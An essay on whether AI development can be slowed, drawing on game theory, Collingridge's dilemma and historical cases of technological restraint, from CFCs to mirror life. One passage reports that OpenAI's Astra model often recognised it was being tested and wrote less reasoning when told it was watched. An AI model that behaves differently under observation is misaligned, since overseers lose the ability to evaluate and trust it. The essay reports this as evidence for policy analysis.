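The capital invested in AI makes it hard to withdraw existing systems, and somewhat less hard to stop training stronger ones, because a finished data centre can earn money by running the models that already exist. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers risks from AI, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using the current ones. But many investors have paid for growth that today's models may not deliver, and The Next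 Web reports that the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Companies in that position will find it hard to tell shareholders that they are delaying the next model.

Groups outside the companies also have an interest in the transition continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a network of banks, venture capitalists, research organisations and defence agencies around the leading American AI firms, and heavy state support in China. Hughes found that firms seldom abandon what they have invested in. Elmer Sperry, the American inventor who developed a gyrocompass, rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line for something new, so he often had to set up a company himself.

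Jedlička's main argument, though, is that accounts of AI's advance leave out the resistance it provokes. People who dislike a technology's effects on them organise, and politicians notice. According to 80,000 Hours, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, with little difference between the parties. Sovacool and colleagues likewise argue that large systems later face challenges and can decline, and their examples include American streetcars and British coal. They cite work showing that social and regulatory movements can break a system's momentum when technology is changing at the same time, whereas Hughes had earlier thought it took something as large as a war.

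*Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, describes how the car became necessary in much of the United States. People built distant suburbs that only drivers could reach, and cities dismantled public transport. A city that brought back trams would now have to serve neighbourhoods too spread out for them. This dependence is deeper than the kind sunk capital creates, and AI has not had time to produce much of it. Once employers have redesigned most office jobs around AI agents, company accounts will no longer show what it would take to withdraw them.

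### Learning about harm too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to control a technology early. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car from the early twentieth century, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Tarring the roads solved that problem but also made driving more attractive.

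Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve the dilemma. A gambler at roulette knows every possible result and its odds, but the commission could not even have listed the effects cars would have. Collingridge therefore recommended technologies whose faults show up quickly and are cheap to correct. In practice this favours small units, short construction times, and keeping alternatives in use so that no single design becomes indispensable.

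The longer a technology takes to build, the more of it can be ordered before a fault is discovered. Suppose an electricity company orders one power station a year, each station takes eight years to build, and a serious design fault appears after three years of operation. By then the company will have ordered eleven stations with the fault. If each station took two years to build, it would have ordered five. Collingridge criticized nuclear power largely for this reason, since its plants were big, slow to build and useless for anything else.

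Staying flexible has drawbacks. Large plants are often cheaper to run than small ones, and a country that maintains three competing designs learns less about each of them. Some technologies are also of little use on a small scale. Half a railway network carries much less than half the traffic, so a government that insists on small, reversible steps may never find out what the full system could do.

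Later critics have questioned the dilemma. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), doubt that ignorance gives way to knowledge in such a tidy order, and argue for assessing technologies while research is still under way. People can often judge a project's purpose long before they can predict its effects. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek studied online comments about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, and found people rethinking what privacy meant as they discussed the device. This makes the dilemma worse, because if a technology changes people's values, a later generation may see no harm in something that would have appalled an earlier one.

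Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's argument poorly because the warning came early. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, a year after the fuel went on sale, and public health experts argued against it in 1925. Governments took another half century to begin phasing it out. Their uncertainty about the effects of low doses contributed to the delay, but the industry's influence mattered at least as much. Research into harms is of limited use unless someone is able and willing to act on the results.

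AI does well on some of Collingridge's tests. Companies replace their models often, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. AI does worse on the discovery of faults. Collingridge's dilemma assumes that experience will eventually show what a technology does, which may not hold for AI. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told the model that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. People could lose the ability to control a system like this easily before they learn what they need to know about it.

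### Two kinds of race

Competition can prevent anyone from responding to a danger, even if everyone knows about it. Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both slow down, each gets 4 points, because they have time to make their systems safe. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it loses its customers and gets 0. The result depends on what a developer gets by racing alone.

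| Payoff to one developer | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 4 | 0 |
| It races, and a lone racer gets 5 | 5 | 2 |
| It races, and a lone racer gets 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the lone racer gets 5, each developer does better by racing, whether the other slows (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if they both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival would slow would still get more by racing.

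Now suppose the lone racer gets only 3, because an accident with a hastily built system would hurt the winner too. This version is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A developer that expects the other to slow with probability *p* gets 4*p* on average by slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by racing, so slowing is better if *p* is above two thirds. It is stable for both to slow and also for both to race, so two developers who would each prefer to slow may still race because they distrust each other. An agreement that lets each side check on the other could be enough to prevent this.

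Which game the developers are in depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose the lone racer gets 5 points if nothing goes wrong and nothing if there is a disaster. At a 20% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 4 points on average, the same as slowing together. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if the chance is lower and a stag hunt if it is higher. At 40%, for example, the lone racer expects 3 points, as in the second version. Two people who disagree about whether AI companies can be persuaded to slow down may therefore be disagreeing about the risk of a disaster.

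Trust is also harder among many developers than between two. Suppose a developer has five rivals, any one of which could spoil a joint slowdown by racing, and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing. The chance that all five slow is only 59%. That is below two thirds, so racing is still the better choice even though each rival is fairly trustworthy.

### Which race AI developers and governments are in

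80,000 Hours argues that AI companies can't be relied on to slow down by themselves. Each week that a company holds back a model, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

This clause is weaker evidence for a prisoner's dilemma than it looks. A company that meant to race whatever happened would gain little from a rule that depends on what its rivals do. A developer in a stag hunt should say roughly "We will keep our safeguards if you keep yours." But the clause can also start a race if one company mistakenly believes that another has cut corners.

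Calls for a slower pace from the heads of the leading companies also settle little. In both games everyone prefers slowing together to racing together, so executives would make the same calls in either. OpenAI's behaviour is more informative. When it discovered how good Astra was at hacking, it paused its largest training run for several weeks to improve security and run more tests, without waiting for anyone else. That is hard to explain if slowing alone is always a mistake. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than a year's pause would, and OpenAI had its own reasons to keep a model like that secure.

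The best test would be to observe a company that is sure its rivals have slowed. Nobody has been able to do this, so the evidence fits both games. On balance, it suggests that companies will accept small costs on their own, but larger ones only if their rivals do too.

The same rivals also meet repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers have agreed to slow down, and if either cheats, both will race from then on. The cheater gains 1 point now (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). Keeping the agreement is the better choice if the chance of each further round is above one third. Airlines and oil producers can sustain informal agreements partly because they expect to compete for years.

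AI that does research could remove this protection. 80,000 Hours argues that a company that pauses for a month now falls about a month behind. If a competitor's AI systems could do all the work of AI research, they might make several months' progress in that time and keep pulling ahead. The first company to cheat could then win a lead that no later punishment would undo, which would turn a repeated game into a single decisive one. OpenAI reports that its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work, though much of that work may not turn into faster progress. If developers expect AI to reach this point, an agreement made well before then has a better chance than one made just before.

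States have more power than companies to make an agreement hold, but also more reason to fear losing. Jedlička notes that the US government considers leadership in AI critical to continued military dominance, while China spends heavily on AI research partly for military purposes. A general who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other may put the value of racing alone far above 5. But both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. Signing required little of them, so it shows that they recognise a shared danger but not how much they would give up to avoid it.

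The two governments may see the situation differently. Suppose the first believes that a lone racer would get 3 and the second believes it would get 5. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would prefer to slow down with a partner it could trust, but if it understands what the second believes, it has to race too.

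## When societies have given up or held back a technology

Societies have sometimes abandoned a technology they already had, or declined to build one that seemed within reach. These cases partly test the belief that somebody will always build whatever is possible, which rivals may come to hold when they can't trust each other to slow down. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising range of promising technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable.

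### The claim that everything possible will be built

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasons that neglected routes to a capability get easier. The first human genome took thirteen years and nearly $3 billion to sequence, and a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day for a few hundred dollars. A few enthusiasts may be able to develop a capability that governments declined to fund a decade earlier.

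The conjecture is weaker than it sounds because it has no deadline, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it in a particular way, or at all. The outcome may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and on chance. Bostrom also accepts that the conjecture could be false, since some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach, or people might never develop it even as other research continues.

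The conjecture's lack of a date matters a great deal. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone develops a dangerous capability, it takes ten years on average. If governments can reduce the chance to 1% a year, it takes a hundred. The conjecture is true in both cases, but people in the second have, on average, ninety more years to prepare. Historical examples can't refute a claim about what happens eventually. They can only test the stronger claim that people will soon develop and use any technology with obvious advantages, whatever anyone decides.

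### Technological determinism

An older idea is that technology follows its own course and society adapts. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill gives you one with industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate about technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its political and economic form.

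In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked whether technologies appear in a fixed order and, separately, whether they determine how people live. He was fairly confident that the order is fixed. He noted that inventors in different places often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that experts can predict roughly what will be possible in a few decades. Most advances are also small steps, and nobody tried to extract power from atoms in 1700. Heilbroner thought the order depends on what each age knows and can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful steam engine until metalworking was as precise as John Wilkinson's.

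Heilbroner was more cautious about how far technology shapes society. A steam-mill needs workers who arrive on time and managers to supervise them, but the Soviet Union had such factories without capitalists. He settled for a "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

Even if Heilbroner was right about the order in which technologies develop, people don't have to take the next step. Nobody could have designed a nuclear reactor before physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, but the discovery didn't oblige anyone to build one. Heilbroner himself noted that some societies have little interest in developing new machines. *Technological inevitability* (2008) also describes the development of a major technology as path-dependent.

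Heilbroner later argued that capitalism makes technical change more predictable because economic pressure guides it, which would mean that ancient examples have little bearing on AI. *No True Scotland*, an essay on which historical cases should count as evidence, disagrees. Nobody has found a clear way to separate "real" technological civilisations from the rest, and slow change can be easier to study because the effects of one invention can play out before the next arrives. These are good reasons to look at old cases, but most of them lack the worldwide competition that surrounds AI, so they can't show whether restraint would last under it.

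### Predictions that AI is inevitable

People have been predicting runaway technological progress for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins with the American historian Henry Adams, who concluded in 1909 from the growth of coal output that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that machines more intelligent than people were bound to arrive, and considered the technical details unimportant. Ten years later he added a social reason, which was that competitors would stop at nothing to be first because so much would be at stake.

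Sceptics of such forecasts also used curves. Theodore Modis argued that growth usually levels off in an S-shape, and in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use that levelled off at about 72% of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini conclude that both sides rely on beliefs about history that technical expertise can't settle.

AI has improved much faster than many sceptics expected. This supports the forecasts of what AI can do, but not the claim that nobody could have prevented this progress. AI systems got better because companies and governments spent enormous sums on them, and they could have spent less.

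Fisher and Severini also argue that believing advanced AI is inevitable helps to bring it about. If powerful competitors all think it is certain to arrive, each will try to build it first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a similar point about technology in general from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that such a belief has real consequences even if it is false. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, the journalist Karen Hao considers talk of inevitability a political choice that shuts down debate and protects a few corporations.

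Persuading developers that a joint slowdown is possible could change the outcome if their race is a stag hunt, in which each prefers to slow down provided the others do. Historical examples of restraint wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would still do better by racing, whatever the others did.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that societies have rejected technologies several times. It is responding to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose book *The Coming Wave* treats the spread of powerful technologies as close to unstoppable. If he is right, a campaign for a moratorium on AI would be hopeless. The strength of the paper's reply depends on which technologies societies rejected and why.

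### Cereals in Neolithic Britain

In 2012 the archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued that the descendants of Britain's first farmers gave up cereals in much of the mainland. They collected radiocarbon dates for charred plant remains and counted how many fell in each period. Cereals were common in the first few centuries of farming, became scarce from roughly 3300 BC, and did not become common again until around 1500 BC. Hazelnut shells remained common. On this reading, people kept their cattle and pigs, gathered wild plants, and grew little grain for well over a thousand years.

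No ruler ordered the shift from cereals to herding. Stevens and Fuller thought that a worsening climate had made harvests unreliable, and herding would have been safer. People still organised large projects. During the centuries when cereals were scarce, they built Silbury Hill, an artificial mound in Wiltshire that *No True Scotland* compares to the pyramids of Giza in age and volume.

Other archaeologists dispute how far the retreat from cereal farming went. Grain usually survives only if somebody burns it by accident, whereas people threw hazelnut shells on the fire as rubbish, so shells are likely to be over-represented. Rosie Bishop, who studied the Scottish evidence, argued in 2015 that farmers there went on growing cereals. But direct dating has shown that some grains found in pits in southern England are much younger than the pits, because they had moved down through the soil, and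 this makes the gap in cereal growing there look more real. Most likely, the retreat was large in the south and smaller, or absent, in parts of Scotland.

People in Britain were able to give up cereals because there were few of them and they had other food, including beef and hazelnuts. They could also take cereals up again, since farmers on the Continent and on some Scottish islands had never stopped growing them. Nearly 70 million people live in Britain now, too many to feed on beef and hazelnuts.

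### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543, and local smiths soon learned to copy them. Within a few decades, Japanese armies were using guns on a scale that few European armies could match. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword, an almost unique step. The Tokugawa family, which took control of the country in the early seventeenth century, restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths, required official approval for orders, and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought the samurai also disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. These limits lasted until American warships arrived in 1853.

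Historians of Japan have discredited much of this story. David Howell found that villages kept large numbers of guns, mostly to frighten boar and deer away from crops, and that in some places farmers had more guns than the samurai did. The government registered and licensed guns but never tried to abolish them, and the regional lords kept theirs in storage. Japan had mostly stopped fighting wars, so it had little reason to improve its weapons, and its guns in 1840 were still much like those of 1600.

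Japan had excellent gunsmiths but let its firearms technology stand still for over two centuries. It could do so because one government controlled the whole country, contact with foreigners was limited, and no enemy was near enough to exploit the weakness. That last condition ended when American ships arrived, and Japan quickly abandoned its restraint. In the civil war of 1868, both sides fought with imported rifles.

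### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years without waiting for other countries to do the same. Nixon's advisers saw little military use in weapons that took days to work, depended on the wind and might infect American troops. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Another argument was that germs were a cheap way for poor countries to threaten rich ones, so a rich country gained if everyone regarded them as forbidden.

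States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it gives nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that made civilian medicines as a cover, did much of this work and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

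Biological weapons are the most awkward case for anyone who hopes to hold back a technology by treaty. The Soviet Union, a leading party to the Biological Weapons Convention, cheated for nearly twenty years, and the others couldn't prove it because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Yet the American decision in 1969 to give up these weapons has lasted for more than half a century. Nearly all states have joined the convention and none openly claims a right to the weapons, though the restraint worked best on governments that didn't much want them.

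Bostrom's point about neglected routes also applies here. The convention did not stop biology from advancing, and far smaller groups can now use techniques that only a large state programme could attempt in 1972. Restraint by governments does less good each year unless somebody finds a way to extend it to these groups.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six, with a seventh under construction. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that September, decided to end the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and destroyed the designs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, after they had been dismantled. International inspectors then checked the account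 by reviewing the production records and visiting the sites.

South Africa's government had wanted nuclear bombs mainly because it feared a war with Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. By 1989 Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Many observers suspect that the white minority government also knew it might soon lose power and didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. De Klerk could give up the bombs quickly because most of the public had never heard of the programme and few people depended on it. It employed only a few hundred people at a time, supported no export industry, and wasn't a major source of jobs for voters in any town.

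South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons has held for more than thirty years, but the country kept its highly enriched uranium, by outside estimates about 220 kilograms, enough for several weapons. The loss of tacit knowledge would now slow any attempt to rebuild them, since the people who built the original bombs have retired or died.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used successfully for about half a century. The American chemist Thomas Midgley developed them in 1928 as a safe coolant for refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC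 spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments initially agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew and substitutes improved, they tightened the limits, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for much of their switch to substitutes. Every United Nations member state has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered.

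A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined it. Once most large markets had joined, a country that stayed out could no longer gain much by producing CFCs.

Violations of the ban on CFCs could be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within a couple of years. Instruments thousands of kilometres from the factories, including some in Hawaii, had detected the breach, whereas biological weapons research cannot be monitored remotely in this way.

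Undoing the damage is taking much longer than ending CFC production did. CFCs remain in the air for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Some of the replacements also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. People kept using refrigerators and spray cans, so in the terms used earlier, the world redirected a technology and reversed only the use of one ingredient.

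In *Technologies in Decline*, a 2023 book they edited with two colleagues, Koretsky and Stegmaier mention the CFC ban as one of the few successes among modest political efforts to remove a technology. They argue that scholars have studied how technologies arise far more than how they disappear, and that decline isn't innovation in reverse. An inventor has to win supporters, while a government that closes an industry has to deal with people who already depend on it. Old technologies often survive in niches, as DDT does in controlling disease-carrying insects. Some come back, as coal did in parts of Europe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies. A phase-out may therefore need defending long after it seems complete.

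### Mirror life

All of these technologies existed before anyone gave them up, but mirror life does not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. If mirror bacteria found enough usable nutrients, they might spread through soil, water, plants and animals, and nobody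 would know how to remove them. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it.

Several of the signatories had worked towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received American government money for such research and gave it up. Scientists continued the discussion in 2025 at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester. Few defended building a mirror bacterium, so they argued mostly about which steps towards one should be off limits. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce small ones without any living cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, would be valuable for producing larger ones but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell.

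Mirror life offers a rare chance to escape Collingridge's dilemma, because researchers have identified a possible harm before any company, profession or government depends on the technology. At this early stage, however, the warning rests on theory. Some biologists think the danger is too remote or uncertain to justify limits on useful work, and there may be no safe experiment that would settle the matter. No treaty forbids mirror life, so restraint still depends largely on the judgement of researchers and their funders, who have given up little so far. Restraint will be harder to maintain if mirror cells become easy to make or a company sees a profitable use for one.

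### Nuclear power in three countries

The same technology can be much harder to stop in one country than in another. Bergen compares the early decades of nuclear power in India, France and the United States, roughly 1945 to 1980, and argues that a programme keeps going as long as its machines, its institutions and the public reasons for it support one another. When they no longer do, the programme becomes vulnerable, but only if critics have enough information and power to act on the mismatch.

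India's programme was the hardest to stop. After independence in 1947, its leaders made nuclear energy a symbol of national progress. In 1954 the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed a three-stage plan in which each generation of reactors would help to make fuel for the next. The nuclear department answered directly to the prime minister, worked largely in secret, and did both civilian and military research. From the 1950s to the 1980s, it received about a quarter of the country's research spending. Outsiders learned little about the safety problems that occurred and could do even less about them. When Bergen wrote, India still got only about 4% of its electricity from nuclear power, so the programme survived far more because of its political support than because the country depended on the reactors.

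France changed the design of its reactors but kept its nuclear programme. Its atomic energy commission had favoured a French type that was good at making plutonium for weapons. The state electricity company wanted cheap power and argued that success should be measured by a competitive price per kilowatt-hour. It had won the argument by the end of the 1960s, and France adopted an American design. Bergen calls this a partial reversal that arguably helped French nuclear power to succeed. The reactors went on to supply over 75% of the country's electricity. Redirecting a technology can make it harder to halt later, because the improved version attracts more users and investment.

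In the United States, the expansion of nuclear power stopped. Private companies built the plants, and one federal agency both promoted the industry and regulated it. In the 1970s environmental groups used the courts and new laws to challenge the industry. Congress split up the agency, safety rules became stricter and costs rose sharply. Orders had already fallen when an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979 ended most of the remaining interest. The existing reactors kept running, and decades later they still supplied about 19% of American electricity. There is still no permanent disposal site for their waste.

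Three countries are too few to show that openness makes a technology easier to stop. American utilities also faced high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand in the 1970s, which would have hurt them under any regulator. The halt wasn't final, either. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart after closing it in 2019.

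Bergen also points out that keeping a technology reversible is difficult because the stable routines and organisations that help make it useful also make it hard to remove. A nuclear programme that a government could cancel at any moment might never attract the engineers and money it needs to produce electricity.

### Conditions that help, and how far to trust them

Four conditions seem to make restraint easier: people have a substitute, few producers have to agree, others can detect a breach, and the technology has little military value. The entries below are rough judgements, and readers could reasonably reach the opposite judgement on several.

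| Case | Substitute | Few producers | Visible breach | Low military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals in Britain | Yes | No | No ban to breach | Yes | Scarce for over 1,000 years in the south, less clearly in Scotland |
| Guns in Japan | Yes, in peacetime | Yes, under licence | Partly | Only in peacetime | Little improvement for over 200 years |
| Biological weapons | Yes, for nuclear powers | No | No | Disputed | American programme ended, Soviet one grew |
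| South African bombs | Partly, through diplomacy | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, by 1989 | All dismantled, uranium kept |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
| Mirror life | Partly | Yes, so far | Probably not | Unclear | Held back since 2024 |

CFCs meet all four conditions, and their phase-out is the most complete deliberate success in the table. Biological weapons meet the visibility condition least well, and a major power cheated on their ban on a huge scale. Failed attempts also fit the pattern. In 1899 several European powers agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and before long both sides were firing gas shells. In 1949 the American government's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three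 months later, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first.

The pattern is suggestive at best. Four conditions that can each be present or absent allow sixteen combinations, and six cases cover fewer than half of them. The conditions also affect one another. CFCs had substitutes partly because the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop them, so a government that waits for a substitute before it acts may wait longer than necessary.

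Advanced AI meets these conditions only in part. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But outsiders can't easily tell what the computers inside are doing, and both the United States and China expect military benefits. Specialised tools could replace general agents for some purposes, though probably not for the ones that attract the most investment. Judged roughly by these conditions, AI is in some respects easier to hold back than biological weapons, but much harder than CFCs.

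All such comparisons suffer from a selection problem. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, many of which need further study. We can't tell from this list how often restraint works, because we don't know how many serious attempts were made. If all 160 cases were successes, the success rate would be 80% for 200 attempts but only 1% for 16,000.

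Some entries on such lists may not be examples of restraint. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, perhaps partly for cultural reasons, but their batteries were also heavy and weak. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore counts a case only if an actor had a good chance of gaining substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Neolithic herders fail this test because they were looking after themselves. South Africa probably fails it too, since by 1989 its government expected to gain more from giving up its nuclear bombs than from keeping them. Mirror life comes closer, although so far the researchers have given up only grants and interesting work.

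People sometimes hesitate to pursue a technology even when a great deal is at stake. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, and puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also draws lessons from nuclear power and from trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. These cases don't show that hesitating was wise, because not running a vaccine trial may lead to deaths that a list of such cases leaves out.

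The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because historians will probably never hear of a dangerous proposal that a funder quietly rejected or an idea that a scientist decided not to publish. Evidence from the distant past is also incomplete. *No True Scotland* describes enormous wooden towers that the Kushan empire built near modern Peshawar in the second century, which burned down and left little trace. A society that took an unusual technological path may have left just as little evidence.

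The phase-out of CFCs is a good counterexample to the claim that people always build and use whatever is useful. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every technology, however a historian came across it. To find out how often restraint works, researchers would have to list serious attempts without knowing their results, and only then check how each one ended.

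## The razor's edge between good and bad outcomes

In 1987 governments set their first limits on CFCs too loosely, and they spent the following years tightening them. Some people who work on AI doubt that it will allow second attempts of this kind. They see fast progress as a razor's edge, a picture that combines three claims: outcomes cluster at the very good and very bad ends, small differences in what people do now decide which end a society reaches, and the society cannot go back once it gets there.

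Each claim can be true without the others. A close election between two similar parties may be decided by a few hundred votes, but little depends on the result, and voters can reverse it a few years later. The asteroid that hit the Earth 66 million years ago was catastrophic and irreversible for the dinosaurs, but nothing they did made any difference.

### An unstable threshold

A simple model shows when small differences matter. Suppose many AI developers are each either careful or careless. Every year, each developer looks at three others chosen at random and copies the majority. If a share *x* of developers is careful, the chance that at least two of the three are careful is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, so that is the careful share the following year.

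If exactly half the developers are careful, the share stays at one half. If slightly more than half are careful, the share rises until everyone is, and if slightly fewer are, it falls until nobody is. The midpoint is therefore an unstable threshold, where small disturbances grow by about half each year at first, while small disturbances at the two stable ends die out.

| Careful share at the start | After 2 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
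|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A society where 49% of developers start out careful is almost identical to one where 51% do, yet the two end up at opposite extremes. At 49%, a campaign that raised the share of careful developers by 2 percentage points would reverse the outcome. At 20%, the same campaign would not change the outcome, because it would have to win over more than 30% of developers, and at 80% it would be unnecessary. Since a society is on a razor's edge only when it is near a threshold, anyone who claims that it is on one has to show roughly where the threshold is, as well as that the two outcomes are far apart.

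Near the edge, the share also changes slowly at first. Two years after starting at 0.51, it has reached only 0.52, and an observer with imperfect data couldn't tell which way it was heading. A few years of little visible change are therefore weak evidence that nothing important is happening.

Faster progress doesn't move the threshold in this model, but it leaves less time to act, as it did with the subscription tax. If developers copied one another every month instead of every year, a society that started at 0.49 would have almost no careful developers left after two years.

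Nobody knows where a real society stands. If every starting point between 0 and 1 were equally likely, winning over 2% of developers would have a 2% chance of changing the outcome, because it would matter only if the society started between 0.48 and 0.50. That chance may still be well worth the effort when so much is at stake, so people can have good reason to work on AI safety without believing in a razor's edge.

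### Event horizons and narrow paths

The razor's-edge picture has no single author. Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why published a popular early version in 2015, describing superintelligence as a tripwire. Following Nick Bostrom, Urban divided all possible outcomes into two broad categories, roughly extinction and something close to immortality.

Heads of AI companies have since used related images, not all with the same meaning. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Yet he also called progress "one smooth curve" and expected society to make plenty of mistakes, learn from them and adapt. He claimed that there is no way back, but not that small differences would decide the outcome.

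By the summer of 2026, several executives were saying that the singularity was close or had arrived. The word usually means the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, or the point beyond which nobody can predict the future. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in its "foothills", and that Altman and Elon Musk said in July that it was already here. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes two sceptics. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined their terms. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive, agreed that AI was advancing unusually fast but saw no evidence that people had passed a point of no return.

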